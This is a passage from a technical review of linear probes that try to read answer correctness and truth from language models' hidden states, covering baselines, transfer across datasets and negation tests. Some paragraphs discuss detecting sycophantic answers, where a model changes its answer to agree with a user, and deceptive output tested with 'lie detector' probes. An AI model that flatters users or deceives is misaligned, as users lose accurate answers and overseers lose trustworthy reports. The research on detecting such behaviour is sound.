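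One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Gemma's candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which gives eight right-wrong pairs. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, compared with five for the judgment of truth, three for token probability and two for length-adjusted token probability.

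In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the probe scored the added reference answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had never produced it. Gekhman and colleagues interpret this as knowledge that the model has but cannot generate. The probe may also have partly learned to recognise the database's wording, which the added reference answers share. In its training set, the right answers all matched that wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled freely at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random.

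The comparison also favours the probe because the probe was trained on graded answers and the output scores were not. A probe on a different model that reads the same questions and candidate answers would be a fairer baseline.

The advantage was modest in practice. Choosing the candidate with the highest probe score gave the right answer to 23.7% of questions on average, compared with 22.3% for token probability and 21.2% for greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. The samples included at least one right answer for 44.3% of questions. All the models in the main experiment were instruction-tuned, so the study doesn't show whether post-training caused the gap, which could be much the same in their base versions.

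### A signal early in the reasoning

The probe in *Inside-Out* is applied to finished answers. Kirin looked for a within-question signal before an answer appears, using a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The model had to decide whether a statement follows from a few facts and rules. Kirin sampled four answers per question and trained a probe on the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, excluding answers in which a conclusion appeared within those tokens.

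On the first set of 599 questions, the hidden-state probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a baseline that used the probabilities of the 48 tokens. Difficulty could explain much of this gap, so Kirin built a second set of 1,164 harder questions and added six facts about each question to the baseline, including its length and the number of steps in the proof. On this set, the baseline reached 0.681 and the hidden-state probe reached 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but the confidence interval for the gain included zero.

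The probe was tested on 73 held-out pairs, each with a right and a wrong answer to the same question. It scored the right answer higher in 74% of them (95% interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. Question difficulty cannot explain this result, because it is the same for both answers in a pair. The 73 pairs come from only 43 questions, but a wider check on 237 pairs gave a similar figure of 71%.

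This signal was also present in the text. A classifier using word frequencies from the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the held-out pairs correctly, and a small language model fine-tuned on that text ranked 72% correctly. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the rest, so it may mostly have detected that the model would soon reach a conclusion.

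The effect did not clearly appear elsewhere. The probe ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly on a related version of the model and 53% of 253 pairs on school mathematics problems. Both intervals included chance. Kirin also tested whether the early probe could help decide which finished answers to accept. It added nothing measurable to a baseline that used the agreement among the four answers, their length, their token probabilities and facts about the question.

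### Planting an error in the context

Researchers can also create the wrong version themselves. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps. They paired each clean context with one that had an error planted in an earlier step, such as an intermediate result that was off by one or ten times too large. In five model variants with up to 8 billion parameters, a linear probe separated the corrupted contexts from the clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.985 at its best layer.

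The pairing rules out difficulty as an explanation. The probe also detected kinds of error that were absent from its training data, with an AUROC above 0.91 in every case. But the corrupted number is visible in the text, and anyone can find it by checking the arithmetic. Goel and colleagues argue that the signal comes from the model's computation, because a probe on the last token scores exactly 0.5 before the first layer. Almost any signal would produce that score, since the last token's initial vector contains no information about earlier tokens. After one layer, the AUROC was already about 0.9. A single layer can do little computation to check arithmetic, so cues such as unusual numbers probably contribute.

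They then applied the same probe to the corrupted contexts alone and tested whether its score predicted which planted errors would make the final answer wrong. The AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.53. They conclude that a probe can detect an error without predicting its consequences.

The conclusion is reasonable, but this is a weak test of correctness probes. The probe's training labels recorded whether a context contained a planted error, and in this test every context did. A probe trained on the final answers might have done better. The test also counts a failure only when the model solves the clean version of a problem and fails the corrupted one, so problems it fails both times count as non-failures. The instruction-tuned models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, and the planted errors lowered this by 4 to 8 percentage points, so there were few failures to predict and most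 of the "non-failures" were also wrong answers.

### Length, format and the text of the answer

Answers to the same question can still differ in length and format. In one of Kirin's tests, a probe applied to complete answers picked one of four answers to each logic question. On 39 questions with both right and wrong answers, it picked a right one 34 times, while random choice would average 23. A selector that used only length and format picked a right one 35 times. It did this well because 34 of the 39 questions had an answer from which no conclusion could be extracted, and in 26 of those 34, avoiding that answer guaranteed a right choice.

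Kirin then resampled until every answer had a readable conclusion. On 32 mixed questions, the probe chose correctly 27 times and the surface selector 24 times, with 20.7 expected by chance. The probe's lead over the selector was too small to distinguish from noise. A within-question test therefore needs its own text baseline, as a test across questions does.

Length can also be a strong competing predictor when a probe is applied to long reasoning. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning traces, the text a reasoning model writes in one attempt, from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. To find where a wrong trace failed, they restarted the model from many points along it and recorded how often it still reached the right answer. They defined the failing step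 as the first one from which the success rate stays at or below 10%.

They compared probes with a rule that places the failing step at a fixed fraction of the trace's length. On 818 failed traces from the smaller model, the rule came within two steps of the failing step 44.6% of the time. Two kinds of probe, one trained on the restart success rates and one on whether the final answer was right, did so 32% to 38% of the time. The rule was more accurate in all 20 runs, which covered both probes, two sets of inputs and five random seeds. This pooled evaluation included traces that the first probe had trained on, which should have helped it. The rule was also more accurate than both probes in every run on problems held out from the first probe's training.

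A third probe, trained directly to find the failing step, scored 46.3% on a different set, where the rule scored 46.9%. Averaging five copies of the probe beat the rule by 2.6 points under one of two training settings. The hidden states may contain some information about the failing step beyond length, and the labels may be too noisy to show more of it.

This comparison concerns where a trace fails. Subhnil and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether a trace fails, using final correctness as the label. It reached an AUROC of 0.81 in both models. A classifier using eleven features of the trace's text, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracks, reached 0.78 for one model and 0.77 for the other.

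They also used residualization, which removes the part of a score that other variables can predict. The first step converts the probe's probability $\hat p_i$ for trace $i$ into log odds. A linear regression then predicts the log odds from a list of control variables $c_i$, and only the remainder $r_i$ counts:

$$r_i = \log\frac{\hat p_i}{1-\hat p_i} - \hat\alpha - \hat\beta^\top c_i$$

The controls were the trace's length, the problem's difficulty and source, the answer's length, and whether the answer was a number. The AUROC of $r_i$ was 0.73 for the smaller model and 0.72 for the larger one. By the bell-curve formula used earlier, the separation between right and wrong traces in the smaller model fell from about 1.26 standard deviations to 0.86, so the controls account for roughly a third of the original separation.

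The remaining 0.73 probably still reflects some question-side information, because the regression removes only the linear effects of the listed variables and a difficulty rating captures difficulty imperfectly. The regression can also remove model-side information. If a model writes more when it is unsure how to solve a problem, length partly reflects that uncertainty, and removing the effect of length discards some of that information. Comparing traces of the same problem would remove difficulty and topic without measuring either. The models attempted nearly every problem four times, so the data would allow this, though length would still need a control.

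### Why ranking answers is not the same as knowing the odds

Within-question tests remove more than difficulty. Suppose a researcher adds a different constant $c_q$ to all the scores for each question:

$$s'(q,a) = s(q,a) + c_q$$

Every $A_q$ stays the same because both members of each pair shift equally. But the constants largely determine whether the probe rates a question's answers as likely or unlikely to be right, and calibration across questions depends on those ratings. In the example, Probe Y ranks the answers within each question perfectly but gives the highest probabilities to the question that the model usually gets wrong. Probe X cannot rank any two answers to the same question, even though it has the success rates exactly right.

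Comparing answers to the same question also cancels information about the model's state when it is the same for every answer. For example, the hidden state at the end of a question may show that the model has not retrieved the fact. All the answers sampled afterwards share that signal, so a within-question test would miss it, even though it could be the kind of uncertainty meant by retained calibration.

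This is an advantage for Gekhman and colleagues, who want to measure factual knowledge. They note that a probe could classify single answers by detecting uncertainty, since a model can recognise an answer as wrong without knowing the right one. Their result is therefore better evidence of hidden knowledge than of hidden calibrated uncertainty. In the Volvo example, the probe ranked all eight pairs correctly but gave the two right answers probabilities of only 0.465 and 0.080.

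The test also excludes questions the model always gets wrong, unless someone supplies a right answer. Some of these consistent errors may be indistinguishable from correct recall.

The study of reasoning traces shows that even a calibrated probe can misestimate the model's chances of success. Before any correction, the correctness probe on the larger model had an ECE of only 0.024. But it assigned a probability of at least 0.5 to 81% of the wrong traces that had become unrecoverable partway through, compared with 47% of the wrong traces that were still recoverable at every tested point. It tended to score unrecoverable traces above recoverable ones (AUROC 0.76). The overall ECE could stay low because about 83% of all traces were right. Another probe on the same hidden states, with different labels and training settings, tended to rank the two groups the other way (AUROC 0.40).

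## Transfer between tasks and datasets

A probe can score well on one dataset by finding either a general sign of correctness or something that predicts success only on that dataset. To distinguish the two, researchers train a probe on one dataset and test it, without retraining, on another. If a model's hidden states encoded a single estimate of whether its answer is right, a probe that found this estimate in trivia questions should also work on biology or arithmetic, while a probe that had only learned which trivia topics the model is bad at should fail there.

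Published conclusions about probe transfer conflict more than the data do. Probes usually transfer between sets of short factual questions and usually fail to transfer between factual questions and mathematics, though explaining these failures is harder than identifying the pattern.

### How to read a transfer matrix

Testing every probe on every dataset gives a matrix of scores. Let $A_{ij}$ be the AUROC of a probe trained on dataset $i$ and tested on dataset $j$. The diagonal entries $A_{jj}$ come from held-out questions in the probe's own dataset. The cost of transfer is then

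$$L_{ij} = A_{jj} - A_{ij}$$

This compares two probes on the same test questions, which matters because success is harder to predict on some datasets than on others. Here is an invented example:

| Trained on | Tested on trivia | Tested on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The trivia probe scores 0.20 lower on mathematics than on trivia. Most of this drop comes from the mathematics set being harder to predict, since a probe trained on mathematics scores only 0.05 higher there than the trivia probe. On trivia, the mathematics probe scores 0.25 lower than the trivia probe.

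Good transfer between two datasets rules out shortcuts that exist in only one of them, but not shortcuts that they share. Models tend to do better on questions about famous people in almost any factual dataset, so a probe that detects fame could transfer between many such datasets.

### Seven datasets and their probe directions

Orgad and colleagues reported an early failure of transfer in 2024. According to *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), probes transferred between similar tasks, such as two kinds of factual retrieval, but not between different ones. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truth.

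Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, looked for a geometric explanation. A language model graded the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The answer-side probes read the hidden state at the end of the answer. The seven datasets cover general knowledge (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), questions about a supplied passage (SQuAD), biology (BioASQ), simple mathematical word problems (SVAMP) and harder ones (GSM8K).

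Probes transferred among the three general knowledge datasets, but did not transfer well to or from biology and mathematics. The cosine similarity between probe directions showed a similar pattern. It was above 0.7 between TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and below 0.5 for most other pairs.

Azizian and colleagues loosely call two directions nearly orthogonal when their cosine is below 0.5. Random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.017, so even a value of 0.2 would suggest that two probes share something. Across pairs of datasets, the cosine correlated with transfer performance at 0.59 and so accounted for 35% of its variance. They treat this geometry as the cause of the transfer failures, but a correlation cannot establish that. The correlation's p-value of $3.8 \times 10^{-5}$ is also what 42 independent pairs would give, but these pairs are not independent because they come from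 only seven datasets.

Sparse probes, trained with a penalty that sets many of the weights to exactly zero, performed as well as the ordinary probes. TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes shared more than 30% of the coordinates they used, while most other pairs shared less than 15%. However, when several coordinates carry similar information, a sparse probe may keep only one, and small differences in the data can affect which one it keeps. Sparse probes trained on separate halves of one dataset would show how much overlap to expect when the signal is the same.

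A two-dimensional plot of the hidden states showed a separate cluster for most tasks, and the difference between right and wrong answers was small by comparison. Azizian and colleagues suggest that this clustering explains the failed transfer. But the distance between clusters cannot lower a probe's AUROC within a test set. If a new task shifts every hidden state by the same vector $m$, then

$$w^\top (h + m) = w^\top h + w^\top m$$

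and every score changes by the same amount, so the order of the answers does not change. The shift could ruin the probe's probabilities, but a lower AUROC requires a further difference, either in the direction that separates right from wrong answers or in how the hidden states vary around the centre of the cluster.

### Training on a mixture of tasks

Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, for each dataset in turn. It performed substantially worse than a probe trained on the target dataset, even though training on several datasets should help if a probe fails because it has learned the peculiarities of one. A more flexible classifier, with 16 small networks and a gate that chooses among them for each input, did no better.

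They also fitted a weighted sum of the probe directions from six datasets to predict correctness on the seventh. This combined probe still did worse than the seventh dataset's own probe, even though its weights were fitted to that dataset's labels. This is their best evidence for task-specific signals, because it shows that the dataset's own probe uses something that no weighted sum of the other six provides.

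However, a single probe trained on all seven datasets was only slightly worse than the seven separate probes. Adding the seven weight vectors worked about as well. Azizian and colleagues take this as more evidence of orthogonality, arguing that overlapping directions would interfere when added. But seven identical directions would add up to the same direction, so the result is also compatible with a shared signal.

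Mixing tasks in one dataset can also let a detector score well by recognizing the task. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) examined RAGTruth, a set of model responses that people checked for unsupported claims. Llama 2 7B made such claims in 86% of the texts it wrote from structured data, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flags every text written from structured data and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.704 for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and 0.746 for the best detector tested. A linear probe on the model's hidden states identified the structured-data task perfectly, so a detector trained on the mixture could easily learn this rule.

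Dubanowska and colleagues then trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, where AUROCs ranged from 0.485 to 0.552. Transfer between the three RAGTruth tasks was also poor, but linear probes in that comparison reached only 0.56 to 0.60 on the task they were trained on, so there was little signal to transfer. The study gives stronger evidence that pooling tasks inflates scores than that no transferable signal exists.

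### Directions learned from multiple-choice answers

Armstrong and colleagues used right and wrong candidate answers from existing datasets, so their results are mostly about whether a given answer is true, not whether the model's own answer is correct. They tested five instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They computed the average difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers from 50 questions, then chose the candidate whose hidden state lay furthest along this direction.

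One study compared correctness directions from three datasets: ARC-Challenge (school science questions), the biology part of MMLU, and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). In three of the five models, every cosine similarity between directions from different datasets had an absolute value below 0.16. The highest in any model was 0.311. The study concludes that models use separate subspaces for different notions of a correct answer, and that this explains when transfer fails.

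The table shows how much each direction changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the answer by its token probability. The task in HellaSwag is to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage.

| Test set | Direction from | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU biology | ARC | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU world history | ARC | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
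| TruthfulQA | ARC | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |
| HellaSwag | ARC | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| HellaSwag | HellaSwag | +6.3 | −4.7 | −16.4 |

The biology results do not fit the geometric explanation. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the science and biology directions were almost perpendicular, yet the science direction raised biology accuracy by 20.4 points. Biology's own direction did not raise it. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the small number of MMLU questions available for fitting (10 to 30 per subject).

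The same noise could explain the low cosine. Suppose two datasets have the same true direction, and each estimate has a cosine of 0.4 with that direction. If the errors are unrelated, the two estimates will have a cosine of about $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$ with each other.

The TruthfulQA results are better evidence of a task-specific signal, because the gap between TruthfulQA's own direction and the ARC direction is 25 to 37 points. That signal may not be a notion of truth, since TruthfulQA's wrong answers often repeat popular misconceptions and the direction could reflect how such answers sound. The ARC direction did badly on HellaSwag, but even HellaSwag's own direction did worse than token probability in two of the three models.

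Armstrong and colleagues also used the ARC direction to choose among five model-generated answers to each TriviaQA question. This gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for a perfect selector. They attribute the poor result to the change from short candidate answers to full sentences. That is plausible, but they did not test it by fitting a direction to full-sentence answers.

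### From trivia to other kinds of knowledge

The best evidence for transfer of a correctness probe comes from *No Answer Needed*. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained question-only probes on TriviaQA in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They then tested the probes on simple sums, GSM8K, and questions about notable people's birth years, the countries cities are in, and Olympic gold medals. They compared the probes with the models' stated confidence and a text baseline, which was a classifier trained on question embeddings from a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

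| Test set | Text baseline | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.73–0.83 |
| Notable people | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.68–0.83 |
| Cities | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Olympic medals | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 | 0.59–0.77 |
| Simple sums | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 | 0.78–0.86 |
| GSM8K | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On TriviaQA itself, the text baseline beat the probe in five of the six models. On the three other knowledge sets and the simple sums, the probe beat both the text baseline and the model's stated confidence in 22 of 24 comparisons. One exception was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on simple sums, where stated confidence scored 0.913 and the probe 0.835. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain a transferable signal of the model's competence that is absent from the question text.

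The pattern supports some such signal, but the probe and the text baseline differ in fitting method as well as input. The probe's direction is a difference of averages, whereas the baseline is a logistic regression, which fits its training data more closely. Simpler fitting alone can improve transfer. The forum post *How well do truth probes generalise?* reports that a probe that also adjusts for the covariance of the hidden states did better than the difference of averages on the dataset it was trained on but worse on others. A difference of averages computed on the question embeddings would be a fairer baseline.

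The probe may also transfer because it detects how familiar the subject is, which can be judged partly from the question alone. Among correctly answered questions about birth years, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores for one model. Information about familiarity would help the probe predict correctness on all three knowledge sets. Answers such as "I don't know", which counted as wrong, had especially low scores, so the probe may also transfer partly by predicting refusals. The same doubt applies to Kazei's transfer from PopQA and TriviaQA to ConfabQA.

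Training the probes on more trivia did not improve their results on GSM8K. Probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well, so the hidden states do help predict success there, but not along the direction learned from trivia. The models solved only 10.7% to 44.3% of these problems, which is low for models of this kind and suggests that they wrote out few or no intermediate steps. The success on simple sums shows that the presence of numbers does not explain the failure on GSM8K. A model may recall the answer to "What is 5 plus 2?" much as it recalls a fact, while a word problem requires several steps.

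### Training on dozens of datasets

Six or seven datasets may not be enough to separate a general signal from local ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) assembled 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task for *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. The hyperplane is the flat boundary where a linear probe switches from "true" to "false". The researchers tested Llama 2 7B Chat on eight datasets of closed-book questions, summaries and sentence completions. The table shows the average accuracy of a logistic regression probe on those eight, where chance is 50%.

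| Training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4 |
| 41 datasets from 14 other kinds of task | 69.2 |
| The same, plus training questions from all eight test datasets | 79.1 |

Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 64.8%. The variety of training datasets mattered more than the number of examples from each, since ten per dataset worked about as well as 800. Liu and colleagues regard this as evidence that a universal truthfulness hyperplane may exist. However, training on the test datasets added another 10 points, so much of what the best probe used was still specific to those datasets.

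Their data also contain a shortcut that more varied data could strengthen. For many tasks without ready-made wrong answers, they asked GPT-4 to write convincing ones, while the right answers came from the original dataset. A probe could therefore learn to recognise GPT-4's writing across many datasets. This shortcut cannot explain all of the transfer, because some also occurred on datasets that came with their own wrong answers. On Story Cloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story, the logistic regression probe reached 70.7%.

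The forum post tested about 1,500 probes on Llama 2 13B Chat, across 18 datasets and eight fitting methods. In middle and later layers, 36% of the probes reached more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the test dataset itself. That threshold can be easy to meet when the best probe is weak. If it gets 62.5% right on a two-choice dataset, random guessing reaches exactly 80% of its accuracy. The post's author replied to a similar objection that the comparison accuracies had seemed sensible, but did not publish them.

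In the post, the datasets grouped by the research paper they came from. Each paper had its own style of prompt, so transfer may depend on a prompt's wording and format as much as on its subject. This would fit the biology results in the studies above, which otherwise seem to conflict. A direction transferred from ARC to MMLU biology, which are both multiple choice, but the probes for BioASQ stayed isolated from those for general knowledge.

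Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile the two sides in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgments. Probes transferred well among all five. The probes failed, with AUROCs of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. They also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, which made a true statement the unexpected one. A probe trained on that last dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, meaning it usually scored false statements above true ones.

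Yet one linear probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each dataset as the best single-dataset probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that failed transfer between two datasets does not rule out a general direction. They propose that general and specific directions coexist. Like Liu and colleagues, they mainly studied the truth of statements or the honesty of responses, so the result applies to correctness probes only by analogy.

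### Why a low cosine does not mean different information

Two probes can give every answer the same score even though their directions are perpendicular. This happens, for example, when the hidden state consists of two numbers that are always equal and the probes have weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$.

A more realistic case adds noise. Let $s$ be $+1$ for right answers and $-1$ for wrong ones, and let both numbers contain it:

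$$h = (s + n_1,\; s + n_2)$$

The noise terms $n_1$ and $n_2$ are independent and normally distributed. In dataset A, $n_1$ has a standard deviation of 1 and $n_2$ has one of 3. In dataset B, these values are swapped. Some feature of the task, such as variation in question length, might cause the larger noise. The best linear probe weights each number by the inverse of its noise variance, which gives weights of $(1, 1/9)$ for A and $(1/9, 1)$ for B. The cosine between these weight vectors is 0.22, even though both probes detect $s$.

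Now suppose there is no shared signal. In dataset A, only the first number contains $s$, and in dataset B, only the second does. All the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The table compares the two cases.

| | One shared signal | Two separate signals |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the probes | 0.22 | 0 |
| AUROC on the probe's own dataset | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| AUROC on the other dataset | 0.70 | 0.50 |
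| AUROC of one probe trained on both | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Both cases produce a low cosine, poor transfer and a joint probe that works on both datasets. The success of joint training is weak evidence of a shared signal, because a single probe can add separate signals together. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones in this way. A better test is to try the joint probe on a third dataset that was not used in training. The probe should do better than chance if that dataset contains the same shared signal, and fail if it has a separate signal of its own.

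Ying and colleagues replaced the ordinary cosine with one weighted by the covariance matrix of the test dataset's hidden states, which is the formula given earlier for the correlation between two probes' scores. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Their data varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so most coordinates of a weight vector barely affected the scores but still affected the ordinary cosine.

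The 98% figure is less surprising than it looks because the probe trained on the test dataset separates right from wrong cases almost perfectly. Any other probe must also separate them well if its scores correlate with that probe's. The measure is a good way to compare two probes, but it does not show why their scores agree or disagree.

The same study has direct evidence that perpendicular directions can detect the same thing. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their datasets, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another on what remained, and repeated this. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another (cosine zero), yet each accurately separated true from false across all the datasets.

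### Which explanation fits the failures

Factual question tasks likely share at least some signal. Azizian and colleagues and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues both found that probes transfer between factual datasets, using different probe positions and models. The shared signal could still be a shortcut, such as how famous the question's subject is.

Lack of variety in the training data explains part of the failure. In the work on the universal hyperplane, training on 41 datasets instead of one raised accuracy by about 15 points. The mixtures of six datasets in the study by Azizian and colleagues may have been too small, especially since they included few tasks similar to biology. Model size may matter too. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the direction transferred between more pairs of datasets in their largest model than in the smaller ones, and a researcher who had earlier published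 on truth directions commented on the forum post that transfer was better in larger Llama 2 models. Azizian and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters.

Features of each task could also hide a shared signal, as in the example with unequal noise. This would explain both poor transfer between two datasets and good results from joint training. If so, probes trained on enough tasks should perform nearly as well on a new task as probes trained specifically for it, but so far they have not.

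Ying and colleagues also found evidence of task-specific signals. After they removed the directions that worked across many datasets, new probes were still accurate on the dataset they were trained on but close to chance on others. Hidden states therefore most likely carry some signal common to factual questions and some specific to each task. There is only weak evidence that a signal for the correctness of a model's own answers extends from factual recall to multi-step mathematics.

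These results don't show whether the task-specific signals are model-side information or shortcuts peculiar to each task, because either would predict success on one task and fail to predict it on another.

### Whether failed transfer counts against retained calibration

Failed transfer would be strong evidence against retained calibration only if calibrated uncertainty had to take the same form in every task. It does not. Consider a model choosing between two one-token answers, $a$ and $b$. If $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the output layer's weights for the two tokens and $h$ is the vector that this layer receives, the share of their combined probability that goes to $a$ is

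$$p(a) = \sigma\bigl((u_a - u_b)^\top h\bigr)$$

The direction that sets this confidence, $u_a - u_b$, depends on the two answers. A model could be perfectly calibrated both when choosing between Paris and Lyon and when choosing between 12 and 14, even though the two directions have nothing in common. A base model therefore does not need a general confidence direction to have calibrated outputs, and a post-trained model could stay calibrated without one.

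Failed transfer weakens the usual argument for retained calibration. If a probe needs new graded answers for every task, its success could come from shortcuts specific to each task. Task-specific uncertainty would produce the same matrix of scores. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to repeat the text baselines and within-question comparisons for each task rather than test more pairs of datasets.

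The transfer results also do not show what post-training changed. Armstrong and colleagues used only instruction-tuned models, and Azizian and colleagues did not compare base models with their post-trained versions. If probes transfer just as poorly in base models, whose outputs are often well calibrated, poor transfer is not evidence that a model has lost calibration.

Ying and colleagues compared base and chat models, though for honesty instead of correctness. In the base versions of Llama at 8 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected answers changed to please the user with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.59 and 0.62. Yet a probe trained directly on such answers in the 70-billion-parameter chat model detected them almost perfectly. Post-training had weakened the link between ordinary falsehoods and answers changed to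 please the user without removing the information about either. If correctness behaves in the same way, a probe could stop transferring between tasks after post-training even though the hidden states still carry information about uncertainty on each task. Checking this would require a full transfer matrix for a base model and another for its post-trained version, each with labels from that model's own answers.

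## Tests built to break a single correlation

A failed transfer between two datasets is hard to interpret because the datasets differ in many ways at once. A narrower test keeps the task the same and changes one property that normally correlates with correctness, to see whether the probe's scores follow that property or correctness itself. Reliance on a correlated property is a well-known problem in image recognition. If every training photo shows cows on grass and camels on sand, a classifier can sort the animals by background, and the flaw stays hidden until it is tested on a photo such as a cow on a beach.

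Most tests of this kind evaluate probes that judge whether a given statement is true, so their results apply to correctness probes by analogy. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) runs such a test on eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies and deception, using a dataset of anti-factual personas.

### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, used negation to test the method of Azaria and Mitchell, whose training sentences were nearly all affirmative. In such a training set, several properties give exactly the same labels as truth:

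| Statement | Used for | True | True and not negated | Names the right country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo is in Norway | Training | yes | yes | yes |
| Oslo is in Chile | Training | no | no | no |
| Oslo is not in Chile | Test | yes | no | no |
| Oslo is not in Norway | Test | no | no | yes |

The negated statements can show which of the three properties a probe has learned, which no amount of affirmative training data can do. A probe that detects truth classifies all the negated statements correctly. A probe that detects "true and not negated" labels them all false, so it is right about half the time. A probe that detects only whether the city and country belong together gets them all wrong.

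Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on three of the last nine layers of LLaMA 30B, a base model with 60 layers. They tested each probe on a topic absent from its training data, then on negated statements about that topic. For a further test, they also trained the probes on the affirmative statements about that topic and negated statements about another. The table gives the range of accuracies over the three layers, in percent.

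| Topic | Affirmative | Negated | Negated, after the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83 | 37–41 | 53–60 |
| Companies | 72–77 | 43–56 | 57–63 |

About half the negated statements were true, so always giving the same answer would score about 50%, as would a probe for "true and not negated". A probe that ignored the word "not" would get about 18% of the negated facts right, since it would be wrong wherever it had been right on the original statement. The actual scores lie between 18% and 50%, so neither account fully describes what the probes had learned.

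They also tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that Burns and colleagues published in 2022. CCS needs no truth labels. It takes pairs made up of a statement and its negation, and looks for a probe whose probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the two are consistent and confident, by minimising the average of

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term of the CCS loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. A probe for truth would satisfy both conditions, but so would a probe that gives 1 to every affirmative statement and 0 to every negated one. Levinstein and Herrmann mostly found the second kind. In the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones. Accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and a CCS probe cannot score below 50% because its two classes can be swapped.

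Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by rescaling the hidden states so that the affirmative and negated groups have the same mean and spread. The rescaling failed here, perhaps because the reported probes were small neural networks. A linear probe would have given the two groups the same average score before converting it to a probability. But better rescaling would not remove the underlying problem, because many properties besides truth satisfy the consistency condition. For example, the probability that a statement is both true and widely believed and the probability that it is false or not widely believed also add up to 1.

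### What the middle layers add

Two later studies dispute the conclusion that these probes cannot find truth. In one, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained new probes on negated statements, using the hidden states of instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. These probes separated true from false as well as probes had on the original statements, so Haller and colleagues attribute the earlier failure to the trained probe rather than to the hidden states.

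Their result is weaker than it appears. In a set of only negated statements, a statement is true exactly when its affirmative version is false. So even if the word "not" had no effect on the hidden states, a new probe could succeed by detecting whether Oslo and Norway belong together and reversing the sign of its weights.

Stronger evidence comes from a probe that works on both affirmative and negated statements without retraining. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes on sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France" and applied them to negated versions. In layers 4 to 10 of the same Llama model, the AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, as expected from a probe that ignores "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both. Whether a statement is true depends on the combination of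 whether the city and country match and whether the sentence contains "not". A linear probe can't compute that combination if the hidden state only records the two separately, so the model must have combined them already.

Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance in the hidden states lies along a direction that reverses under negation and how much lies along one that does not. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 0.38 of the variance and the non-reversing direction for about 0.09. At layer 12, each accounted for about 0.33, and in later layers the non-reversing direction accounted for more.

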